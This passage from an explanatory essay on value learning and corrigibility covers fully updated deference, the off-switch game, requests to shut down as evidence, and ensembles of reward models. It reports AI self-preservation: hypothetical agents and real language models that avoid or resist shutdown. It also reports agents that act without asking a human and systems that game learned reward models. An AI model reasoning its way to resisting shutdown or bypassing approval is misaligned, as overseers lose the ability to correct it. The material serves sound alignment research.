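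| Switch to U2 | Mixed planting | 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.5 |
| Switch to U3 | Flowers and seats | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 |
| Maximise the average of U2 and U3 | Flowers and seats | 8 |
| Shut down | The owner plants what she likes | 0.5 × U2(v₂) + 0.5 × U3(v₃) |

Here v₂ is what the owner would bring about if U2 is correct, and v₃ is what she would bring about if U3 is. Maximising the average is never worse than the first three options, so shutting down is best when

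½ · U2(v₂) + ½ · U3(v₃) > maxₒ [½ · U2(o) + ½ · U3(o)]

The left side has a separate outcome chosen for each candidate, because the owner knows what she wants, while the right side has a single outcome o for both. The assistant may therefore do better by shutting down even if the owner is a worse gardener than it is and her aims differ somewhat from the correct candidate.

In this greenhouse, however, she has little room for error. The best plan is worth 7 under U2 and 10 under U3, so she would average 8.5 even if she always chose perfectly. The assistant can get 8 by putting in flowers and seats, which is nearly the best plan for both remaining candidates. It will shut down only if she would achieve more than 94% of the best possible result.

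### How many candidates, and how different

Suppose n equally likely candidates remain, and each values only the share of resources that goes to its own purpose. If the AI gives a share xᵢ to candidate i, its expected utility is

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n = 1/n

however it divides them. If people would achieve a value of h under the correct candidate, where 1 is the best possible, the AI expects h from shutting down. It therefore defers when h is greater than 1/n, which is 0.5 for two candidates and 0.1 for ten.

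Yudkowsky uses paperclips and staples to show why two candidates may be too few to make an AI defer to people. If only one of these has value and the AI doesn't know which, it can fill half the universe with each and guarantee a utility of 0.5. He thinks this would probably beat anything people could plausibly do. If people could turn only 2% of the universe's resources into the right product, the AI would need more than 50 candidates to defer to them. Yudkowsky expects a realistic class to cover far more than three possibilities, which would give people who pursue the correct one a much greater advantage.

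Adding candidates helps much less if they are easy to satisfy together. The table shows how high h must be for the AI to defer, for three kinds of class. In the middle column, each candidate's value is the square root of its share of the resources, so the first resources it receives matter most. In the last column, resources used for other candidates count 60% as much toward a candidate's value as its own.

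| Candidates | Value equals share | Value is the square root of the share | 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

With this much overlap, the AI never defers to people who would achieve less than 0.6, however many candidates it has.

The AI's willingness to be shut down also depends on how probable each candidate is. If value equals share, the AI's best alternative to deferring is to give everything to the most likely candidate, so it defers only when h exceeds that candidate's probability. A class of a thousand candidates makes the AI no more willing to defer than the paperclips and staples do if one candidate still has a probability of one half after the programmers reach for the switch.

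### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky also gave the main objection to this argument. The AI has a sixth option: avoid being shut down, learn which candidate is correct by watching people, and then maximise it. If the AI would identify the correct candidate with probability q, and a wrong guess is worth nothing, this option is worth about q. Suppose there are ten candidates, people would achieve 0.3 if the AI shut down, and q is 0.95. Acting at once is then worth 0.1, shutting down 0.3, and staying on to learn about 0.95, so the AI prefers to stay on and learn.

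The problem of fully updated deference is that an AI that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them. The problem can arise well before the AI has finished learning, because an AI that expects to do better than people eventually already has a reason to stop them from switching it off. Adding more diverse candidates lowers the value of acting at once, but it doesn't lower q if the evidence is good enough to distinguish between the candidates.

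If designers made the correct candidate impossible to learn, they would also remove the AI's reason to defer. The AI was supposed to defer because people act differently depending on which candidate is correct, but then it can learn the correct candidate by watching them. If people acted the same way whichever candidate was correct, they would produce one outcome for all n candidates. With the candidates in the first column of the table, no single outcome averages more than 1/n, so people could do no better than the AI. If some outcome did suit all the candidates fairly well, the class would not be diverse, and the AI could probably find an even better compromise by itself.

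This dilemma leaves out the case where people's behaviour reveals the correct candidate only after the AI is off. The AI would then have nothing to learn by staying on, although people would still know what to do. But a capable AI could often find other evidence, such as what people said and did before it existed. Uncertainty that no evidence can reduce doesn't help either, because the AI then maximises a fixed average, as with the coin in the sealed box.

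Designers want an AI that treats an attempt to shut it down as a sign that its conclusion will be wrong even after it has considered all the evidence, including the attempt. An ordinary agent takes the attempt into account like any other evidence and then trusts its new conclusion. Yudkowsky compares the belief designers want to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has announced that either choice will be fatal. An AI would similarly have to believe that any conclusion it reached about its goal would be wrong, and that shutting down was the only exception. It isn't clear that any decision theory yields reasoning of this kind that designers could use.

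### Whether staying on would be a mistake

The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov replied that the problem comes mainly from a misspecified class of utility functions, not from deference. The AI stays on because it expects to serve the correct candidate better than people would. If the class includes V and the AI's beliefs are well calibrated, the AI is probably right, and people lose by shutting it down. In Yudkowsky's example, V is none of the three candidates, so the AI gives it a prior of zero.

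He considers the objection that a capable AI can still have false beliefs. A programming error could cause them, but he notes that such errors threaten almost every approach to alignment. He is more concerned that developers may select systems for effective action rather than accurate beliefs, which would make well-calibrated uncertainty hard to maintain. He concludes only that fully updated deference is a weak argument against uncertainty about utility functions, not that such uncertainty is a promising approach.

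Christiano answered that many researchers want deference because they don't expect to get the class right. Uncertainty won't keep an AI correctable after it has used all the evidence, so designers still need a learning procedure that would arrive at the right values given unlimited data. Researchers who doubt that anyone can write such a procedure hoped deference would protect people if the procedure failed, so they can't ignore the case where the class leaves out V.

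After two evenings, with the village well missing from its class, the greenhouse assistant gave its three candidates probabilities of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.91. Suppose the owner now reaches for the off switch. The assistant assigns this a probability of 0.05 if the enjoyment candidate U3 is correct, and 0.5 if either of the others is. The candidates' probabilities become 0.11, 0.39 and 0.50, and the flowers still have the highest average, about 7.3.

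If the assistant could learn for certain which of its three candidates was correct, it would expect a utility of 8.8. It calculates that the owner couldn't do better even with perfect choices, so it has no reason to let her turn it off. If it then settles on U3, it plants the flowers, which are worth −5 under V. If the class had included V, the assistant could have learned about the well and chosen the mixed planting, and staying on would not have harmed her. Both Vendrov's diagnosis and Christiano's answer fit this case.

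Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the same problem with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. If each colour is a separate candidate, the class can be large and diverse, and the AI has a reason to ask people questions. But once it knows the colour, it has no reason to consider their objections to paperclips.

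Christiano thinks uncertainty could still help if an AI will take a long time to learn everything. He reports that Stuart Russell hopes cognitive science can keep pace with AI, so that people always have a model of human values good enough for the systems of the day. Christiano finds this plausible mostly as a temporary measure, or if AI does much of the cognitive science. Another reader asked why designers with a prior good enough to learn human values would put it straight into a superintelligent agent when they could first update it on evidence about people and inspect the result.

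One reader of Yudkowsky's argument pointed out that after a shutdown people would probably use AI again, perhaps a corrected version of the one they had just turned off. This raises h, and if the corrected version would achieve 0.97 where the present one expects 0.95, shutting down is the better option. But the AI makes this comparison with its present class and criterion. It will accept a successor that pursues the same target more skilfully, but it may resist one with a different target, and when V is missing, people need to replace the target.

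The same reader wanted people to have a switch that works whatever the AI decides. Another commenter thought it impossible to build a rational agent that would let people keep changing its mind and never conclude that they were lying or confused. If so, that is a reason to want a switch that doesn't rely on the agent's agreement.

### The off-switch game

Yudkowsky's argument is informal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, prove a related result for a simpler situation. A robot can take an action, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot wants to maximise the person's utility but doesn't know the action's value to her, Uₐ. Being off is worth 0. A rational person allows the action only when Uₐ is at least 0, so waiting beats the robot's next best option by

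Δ = min{ E[Uₐ | Uₐ > 0] · P(Uₐ > 0), E[−Uₐ | Uₐ < 0] · P(Uₐ < 0) }

The first term is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting at once. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The candidates therefore only need to disagree about whether this action is better than doing nothing, whereas Yudkowsky's argument requires them to have very different best outcomes.

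In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Russell in which an AI assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for a traveller. If the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the assistant still has a reason to ask, but a very weak one.

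A weak reason is easy to outweigh if people make mistakes. Neth supposes that the traveller's answer is the opposite of what she wants with probability ε. With the more confident assistant, asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The same calculation for the less confident assistant gives 18 − 26ε, so it would ask even if almost 31% of her answers were wrong. As an AI learns more about what people want, it becomes less willing to accept their errors.

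Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a person who makes random mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about Uₐ follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction)

The slope is how fast the person's chance of approving rises as Uₐ rises, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss that corrections would cause if they were random. As the robot learns, σ² approaches zero and only this loss remains, so the robot stops waiting for anyone who sometimes makes mistakes. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that, when the human has bounded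 rationality, an AI will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. Making it more uncertain gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from.

Neth adds that wanting to learn from people isn't the same as deferring to them. With an error rate of 2%, asking and then obeying is worth 39.7 to the confident assistant. Hearing the answer and then deciding for itself is worth 40, because it would book the hotel whatever the traveller said. That is sensible if the assistant's prior is reasonable, and alarming otherwise. Neth points out that designers now have to specify the right prior over people's values, though they had hoped deference would spare them from specifying those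 values correctly. He also argues that an AI might not value learning at all if it gives extra weight to the worst case, or if it is unsure that it will update its beliefs correctly, as a realistic AI probably should be.

### More rounds and more information

The original game avoids fully updated deference because the robot can learn only from the person's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit and write that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

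*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that repeating the game can have a similar effect. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot and a person share a utility function that only the person knows. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the person responds to the robot's first proposal by telling it to shut off. The robot learns that this action is bad, but it may have another to suggest. If the second action has an even chance of being worth 1 in each of the 99 remaining rounds, staying on to propose it is worth 49.5, and shutting off is worth 0.

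A third possible answer, "wait", solves this version of the problem. The person can then reject one action without ending the game, so an order to shut off implies that nothing else the robot could do is worthwhile. This again assumes that the person is right, which is less likely when the robot proposes long and complicated plans. Breaking the plans into small steps makes them easier to judge but requires constant questions, and a robot that takes the value of people's time into account will sometimes act without asking. Still, the robots that disobey in these examples mostly pause or look for more information, and seldom go ahead with the action the person rejected.

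Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider what happens when the person and the AI each know things the other doesn't. In one example, an AI has code for deleting files. Only the AI knows whether the code is modern or legacy, and only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

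| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So the AI bypasses a perfectly rational user on legacy code, even though both want the same thing.

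Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. The second result also applies when the person can tell the AI everything she has observed. For a value learner, this includes what she wants, so the theorem is a formal counterpart of fully updated deference. She loses nothing in terms of the shared payoff when the AI doesn't defer, but Garber and colleagues warn that this payoff may not capture all her preferences, which is again the problem of a class that doesn't contain V.

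Between these extremes, giving people more information can make an AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks the user when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the AI's best policy is to ask about only one of the two types of code. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the user has less control.

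### Requests as evidence

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that some well-known theorems make shutdown look harder than it is because they leave out the request to shut down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects from staying on will try to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad compares the situation to that of a dog that wants to eat something unpleasant but drops it when told to. A shutdown request is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, so it should change what the agent expects.

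Suppose continuing is normally worth 1, but there is a one-in-10,000 chance that it leads to a catastrophe worth −1,000. Continuing is then worth about 0.9. If a shutdown request is 100 times as likely when a catastrophe is coming, receiving one raises the chance of catastrophe to about 1%, and continuing is then worth about −9. An agent that makes this calculation will want to shut down. But it can make the calculation only if some candidate in its class counts the outcome as a catastrophe. The greenhouse assistant can be certain that the well will run dry and still see no reason to stop. Carey's robot with the sign error ignores orders for a similar reason.

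Another theorem that Thorstad discusses, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, treats every reward function that fits an agent's training as equally likely. Training then provides no information about situations the agent hasn't met, as in the unrestricted class for the heater. For any reward function that favours shutting down in a new situation, equally likely ones favour continuing. Thorstad objects that real systems do generalise, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. His objection supports a narrower class, or a prior that favours some of its members, over an unrestricted class whose members are all equally likely.

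Experiments with language models suggest that the content of a request matters, though these models don't have an explicit class of candidates. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved a list of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Stating in the instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. In a separate test of three leading models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by also explaining how to comply. None of these tasks involved serious harm, so the results don't show what a model would do if it expected shutdown to sacrifice something important.

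### Deference without uncertainty about the goal

Some recent proposals don't rely on the AI's uncertainty about its goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes an AI that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and that building such an AI is an unsolved problem. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small, fixed set of utilities and proves that they guarantee deference in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. If these methods work in practice, they could protect people even when V is missing from the class.

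Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between histories of different lengths. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that such an agent would not need to be uncertain about its goal. Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button made the game longer. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game while choosing almost at random between lengths. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. Such an agent is just as likely to choose the shorter game no matter how many coins the longer one offers.

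## Diverse candidates and errors the data do not reveal

Diverse candidates can give an agent a reason to accept shutdown and can also help it notice that it has learned the wrong thing. If two candidates fit everything the agent has seen but favour different plans in a new case, the agent can tell that its evidence doesn't settle that case. It gets no such warning if every candidate contains the same mistake, because they all favour the same plan.

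Adding more candidates doesn't help if they all leave out the same important consideration. Suppose the greenhouse assistant's designers produce a thousand candidates by combining tomatoes, variety and enjoyment with a thousand different sets of weights, but none of them counts water from the village well. After watching the owner in her chair for a few evenings, the assistant may find that every candidate that still fits favours the flowers. Adding one candidate that fits those evenings just as closely but also counts water would do more to protect the well than adding another thousand sets of weights.

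### What the training examples leave open

Soares illustrates the danger with a well-known parable. Researchers want a program that can tell whether a photograph of woods contains a hidden tank. They photograph the empty woods one day and the woods with tanks the next. The program does extremely well, even on photographs held out of its training, but it fails on newly taken ones. The first day was sunny and the second cloudy, so the program had learned to recognise dark pictures instead of tanks.

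The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of it, none with a primary source. In some, the program tells American tanks from Russian ones, and in others it relies on the angle of the shadows or on how the film was developed. The story likely began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s, about a project whose researchers had in fact chosen their photographs carefully enough to avoid the problem. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues report a similar story that they heard from Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher. He told them that his laboratory had once prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and that a classifier identified the bugs very accurately by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

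The hypotheses "contains a tank" and "is dark" classify every photograph from those two days the same way, including the ones kept for testing. A thousand more photographs from the same days would not change the odds between them.

Soares expects the same mistake in value learning. Suppose designers give high ratings to real cases of happy people and low ratings to real cases of pointless suffering. A candidate that assigns high value to happy people fits all the ratings, but so does one that assigns high value to human-shaped things that proclaim happiness, and the second may well be simpler. The two candidates rate animatronic copies of happy people differently. Designers could easily forget to include such copies with a low rating, because it seems too obvious that they have no value. The agent could then end up making animatronic figures even though every rating is correct, whereas Hibbard's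 system made them because its goal left out what matters about people.

### Asking where the candidates disagree

Soares wants a value learner to identify where its training data are uninformative and ask its operators about those gaps, which he calls ambiguity identification. Taylor and colleagues describe an approach from the field of active learning. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the labelled data well enough, looks for a case on which these hypotheses disagree, and asks a person to label it. In the parable, a photograph of a tank on a sunny day would be enough. For the happiness data, the learner could ask about an animatronic copy.

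Whether an agent asks a useful question depends on its class of utility functions, as the greenhouse heater example shows. With the class of ranges, the assistant has a reason to ask about setting 10, and either answer eliminates half of the remaining candidates. With the class of thresholds, it is already certain about that setting and doesn't ask. With the unrestricted class, it has to ask about all six unlabelled settings.

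A learner with a very wide class of utility functions has too many questions to ask its programmers. Soares imagines one that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. Its programmers lose interest long before it asks whether brains are necessary. If there are 1,000 such questions and it asks 20 a day in random order, it will take about 25 days on average to reach the one about brains. It could instead start with the questions whose answers are most valuable, as Dewey's value learner would, but to do so it needs a prior under which brains are more likely to matter than wind.

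Soares suggests two possible sources for such a prior. One is research on how people learn concepts from a few examples. The other is the system's model of its operators, which may already imply that they care more about brains than about breezes. Designing a system to use this information correctly is difficult, and again requires a rule connecting facts about people to what is valuable.

Taylor and colleagues add that a Bayesian classifier can be uncertain about the effect of light only if it has a variable for light. Most work on active learning assumes either a very simple class or new cases that resemble the old ones. An army that learned how the tank detector worked might disguise its tanks, and the guarantees from that work would no longer hold. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one in, say, 95% of cases. Taylor and colleagues consider that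 insufficient where a single error could be very harmful.

### Training predictors to disagree

Active learning needs hypotheses that make different predictions, but training an ordinary neural network produces only one hypothesis, which usually relies on the simplest feature that works. Training several networks separately may not help, since they all tend to rely on the same feature. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe DivDis, a method that trains predictors to differ. In their main example, the labelled images show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a predictor could learn to recognise either the animal or the background.

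DivDis uses one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which makes its own predictions. Every head learns to label the training images correctly. The heads also receive a second set of images without labels, on which their predictions should be statistically independent of one another. Training minimises

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ · Σ_{i≠j} I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ · Σᵢ D(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

The parts are these:

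- L(fᵢ) is the error of head i on the labelled images.
- I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads, which measures how much one head's predictions on the unlabelled images reveal about the other's. It equals D(p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) · p(ŷⱼ)), where ŷᵢ is the prediction of head i and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- The last term keeps each head's overall mix of labels close to an expected mix p(y), so that a head can't differ from the others merely by calling every unlabelled image a cow.
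- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

Suppose the unlabelled images show cows and camels on grass and sand, with all four combinations equally common. A head that recognises animals and a head that recognises backgrounds agree on half of these images, and neither head's answer helps predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero. Two identical heads have a mutual information of one bit, as do two heads that always give opposite answers. Because a head that reverses another's answers still relies on the same feature, the method doesn't simply reward disagreement.

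The method finds the unlabelled images on which the heads' predictions differ most, and a person labels a few of them. The method then keeps the head that gets the most right. In the example, one labelled picture of a cow on sand could be enough to choose between the heads.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds. In the training set, every waterbird appeared over water and every land bird over land. They scored each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background, out of four, that it classified worst. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two predictors. Using labels to choose between two ordinary predictors raised the score only to 36.0%, because both predictors scored poorly. DivDis with four labels also outperformed two other methods that used 128.

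DivDis also did well at recognising tumours in images from a hospital absent from the training data, scoring 90.4% against 86.7% for the next best method. It did less well on pictures of celebrities where the misleading feature matched the label most but not all of the time. When researchers tuned each method for its worst group, DivDis scored 55.0% on that group and the best rival scored 81.1%.

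*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the method depends heavily on the unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when the misleading feature matched the correct label in half of the unlabelled cases. D-BAT, a similar method that, unlike DivDis, rewards outright disagreement, worked best when the feature never matched the label. Moving away from the best mixture could lower accuracy by 30 percentage points. If the unlabelled images contain only cows on grass and camels on sand, no training objective can use them to separate animals from backgrounds. For the same reason, a value learner that relied on this method would need some animatronic copies among its unlabelled outcomes, though nobody would have to rate them beforehand.

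Even very diverse hypotheses can all be poor. Suppose the owner would consider four new planting plans good. Six candidates each rate a different pair of plans as good and the other two as bad, and a seventh rates all four as bad. Any two of the seven disagree about at least half of the plans, yet none is right about more than two. Benoit and colleagues prove more generally that, for n unlabelled cases, there can be 2n − 1 hypotheses that differ this much from one another and are all no better than guessing.

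Whether the heads learn sensible features therefore depends, in practice, on the type of network and its earlier training. On two standard tasks, accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the second-best network replaced the best. Adding hypotheses didn't make up for this. D-BAT scored 57.1% on the bird photographs with either two or five hypotheses.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models have tried ensembles to limit over-optimisation, where training keeps raising the score from a learned reward model while the true quality of the answers falls. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure true quality. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on the larger model's choices between answers. The models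 in each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting values of the last layer and the order of the data.

In one set of tests, the system wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and picked the one with the highest score. This score was the average of five reward models' scores, the lowest of the five, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. All three rules improved the final true reward by up to about 30% over the average result with a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when 25% of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, however, averaging still led to over-optimisation, while the two more cautious rules avoided it.

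When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty (a weight of 0.01) for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. With the wrong labels, training on the average increased the variance among the five scores about 2.5 times, so the system had moved towards answers on which the reward models disagreed. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement limited the increase to about 20%.

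Much of the error in this experiment came from random seeds and wrong labels, and five reward models are unlikely to share errors of that kind. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used people's preferences and compared two sources of diversity. They trained five language models from scratch, each with its own random seed and sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

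The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their mean accuracy on summaries of online posts was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models that started from different language models scored the same 16 answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time. They fitted the known comparisons equally well but differed on new ones, which is the kind of diversity a value learner needs.

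The researchers then used reward models to pick the best of several summaries and measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the original system. It won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with five that had started from different language models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so these figures may be too high. When a separate language model that had not seen the preference data was the judge, the more diverse ensemble again did better on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on a helpful dialogue task.

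All the reward models in the ensemble shared some errors. About 8% of the helpful answers in the preference data were lists, but after training with the more diverse ensemble, roughly half of the model's answers were. Summaries became twice as long and copied about twice as much from the original post. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case the reward models all rewarded the same change, so an agent that used disagreement among them to decide when to ask a person would have had no reason to ask. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the system far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

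*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three heads on one shared network worked about as well as three complete reward models, with less compute. This suggests that separately fine-tuned copies of a network add little useful diversity below the last layer.

### How much a thousand opinions are worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a simple formula for how much the members of an ensemble add. Suppose J judges have errors of the same typical size, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. Averaging their scores reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this number of independent judges would:

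J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

| Judges | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.25 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The result cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges there are. When Afrin and Shihab tested real judges, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Using several judges still helped a little. On 120 school maths problems with 32 possible answers each, five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge.

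*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine leading language models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%.

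All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If they had been independent, with the same individual accuracy, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost always have been right. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the majority view may be a debatable standard for some of them.

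Nobody can detect an error that all the judges share by studying the scores alone. If every judge gives lists two points more than they deserve, the scores are the same as if lists really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab state the general case, which is that adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. Disagreement among judges therefore reveals only the errors they don't share.

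*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the system trained on it approaches the behaviour that is best under the true reward. If the reward models share a bias, the system still converges, but to the behaviour that is best under their biased average.

### Where the diversity has to come from

Varying the random seed in fine-tuning helps with errors that come from chance. Varying the pretraining removes somewhat more errors, but Eisenstein and colleagues still got lists and overlong summaries. The next step is to use models from different developers, and *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment with evaluators from four families. A language model solved maths problems, and its reward was the evaluators' average confidence that its solution was right. The model's accuracy improved at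 first and then declined, while the reward kept rising. Like Kohli's panel, these evaluators shared errors despite differing in architecture and training.

DivDis did much better with two heads that shared most of one network. The heads represented different meanings of the labels, and the unlabelled images included cases where those meanings led to different predictions. This is evidence that the range of cases and how the candidates are defined matter more than the number of separate models, though it comes from image classification, where every case has a correct label. Benoit and colleagues found that the architecture still matters, because it influences which alternative meanings the heads learn.

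Designers of a value learner could deliberately include some of these alternatives, such as one candidate that values people's happiness and another that values its outward signs, or one that includes the well and another that doesn't. They would also need evidence from outside the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab recommend two sources that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate judge, because a single source's errors would look just like errors that the whole panel shares.

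Neither step helps if no candidate takes the relevant fact as input, as in the case of the robot with two switches.

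## Choosing an action when the candidates disagree

An agent often has to act before the evidence shows which candidate is correct. Dewey's formula then averages the candidates' scores, and the result depends on each candidate's scale as well as its probability.

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it changes the function's influence on an average. With equal priors, the greenhouse assistant chose plan B, the mixed planting. Suppose the designers had given U1, the tomato candidate, values of 100, 60 and 0 instead of 10, 6 and 0. Plan A (tomatoes only) would then average (100 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 34.3 and plan B 24.3, so the assistant would plant only tomatoes, despite having no new information about the owner. Any multiplier above 2.5 has this effect. Designers therefore have to fix the scale of every candidate in the class.

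A candidate utility function with a tiny probability can still dominate the choice if its scale is large enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism when it happens to someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Someone who found this theory very implausible might still let it decide most of what they did. In a value learner, a candidate with a probability of 0.001 and utility gaps between actions 10,000 times as large as the others' has about ten times as much influence as all the others together.

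### Deciding without a common scale

The simplest rule is to follow the most probable candidate and ignore the rest. Another is to choose the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord compare these rules with averaging, using the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to one that also counts vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to one that forbids eating pork. The view she finds most probable permits only the pie. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Averaging probably favours the curry, because far more is at stake under the views that condemn the other two dishes.

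The first rule depends on how finely someone divides the theories. If Kira were 90% sure of utilitarianism but split that credence equally among ten versions of it, egoism would become her favourite theory with only 10%. A class that contains a thousand weightings of the same few goals has the same problem. Averaging avoids it because ten identical candidates at 0.09 each count as much as one at 0.9. The second rule avoids it when the versions agree about what to do, but neither the first rule nor the second accounts for how much is at stake.

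### Equal ranges and equal variances

Designers can instead use a fixed procedure to put every candidate on the same scale. One procedure gives each candidate's worst available plan a 0 and its best a 1. Another subtracts each candidate's average over the plans and divides by the standard deviation, so all candidates have the same variance. The table shows the averages for the greenhouse with equal priors.

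| Plan | Original scales | U1 multiplied by ten | Equal ranges | Equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tomatoes only | 4.33 | 34.3 | 0.33 | −0.48 |
| B: mixed planting | 6.33 | 24.3 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| C: flowers and seats | 5.33 | 5.33 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

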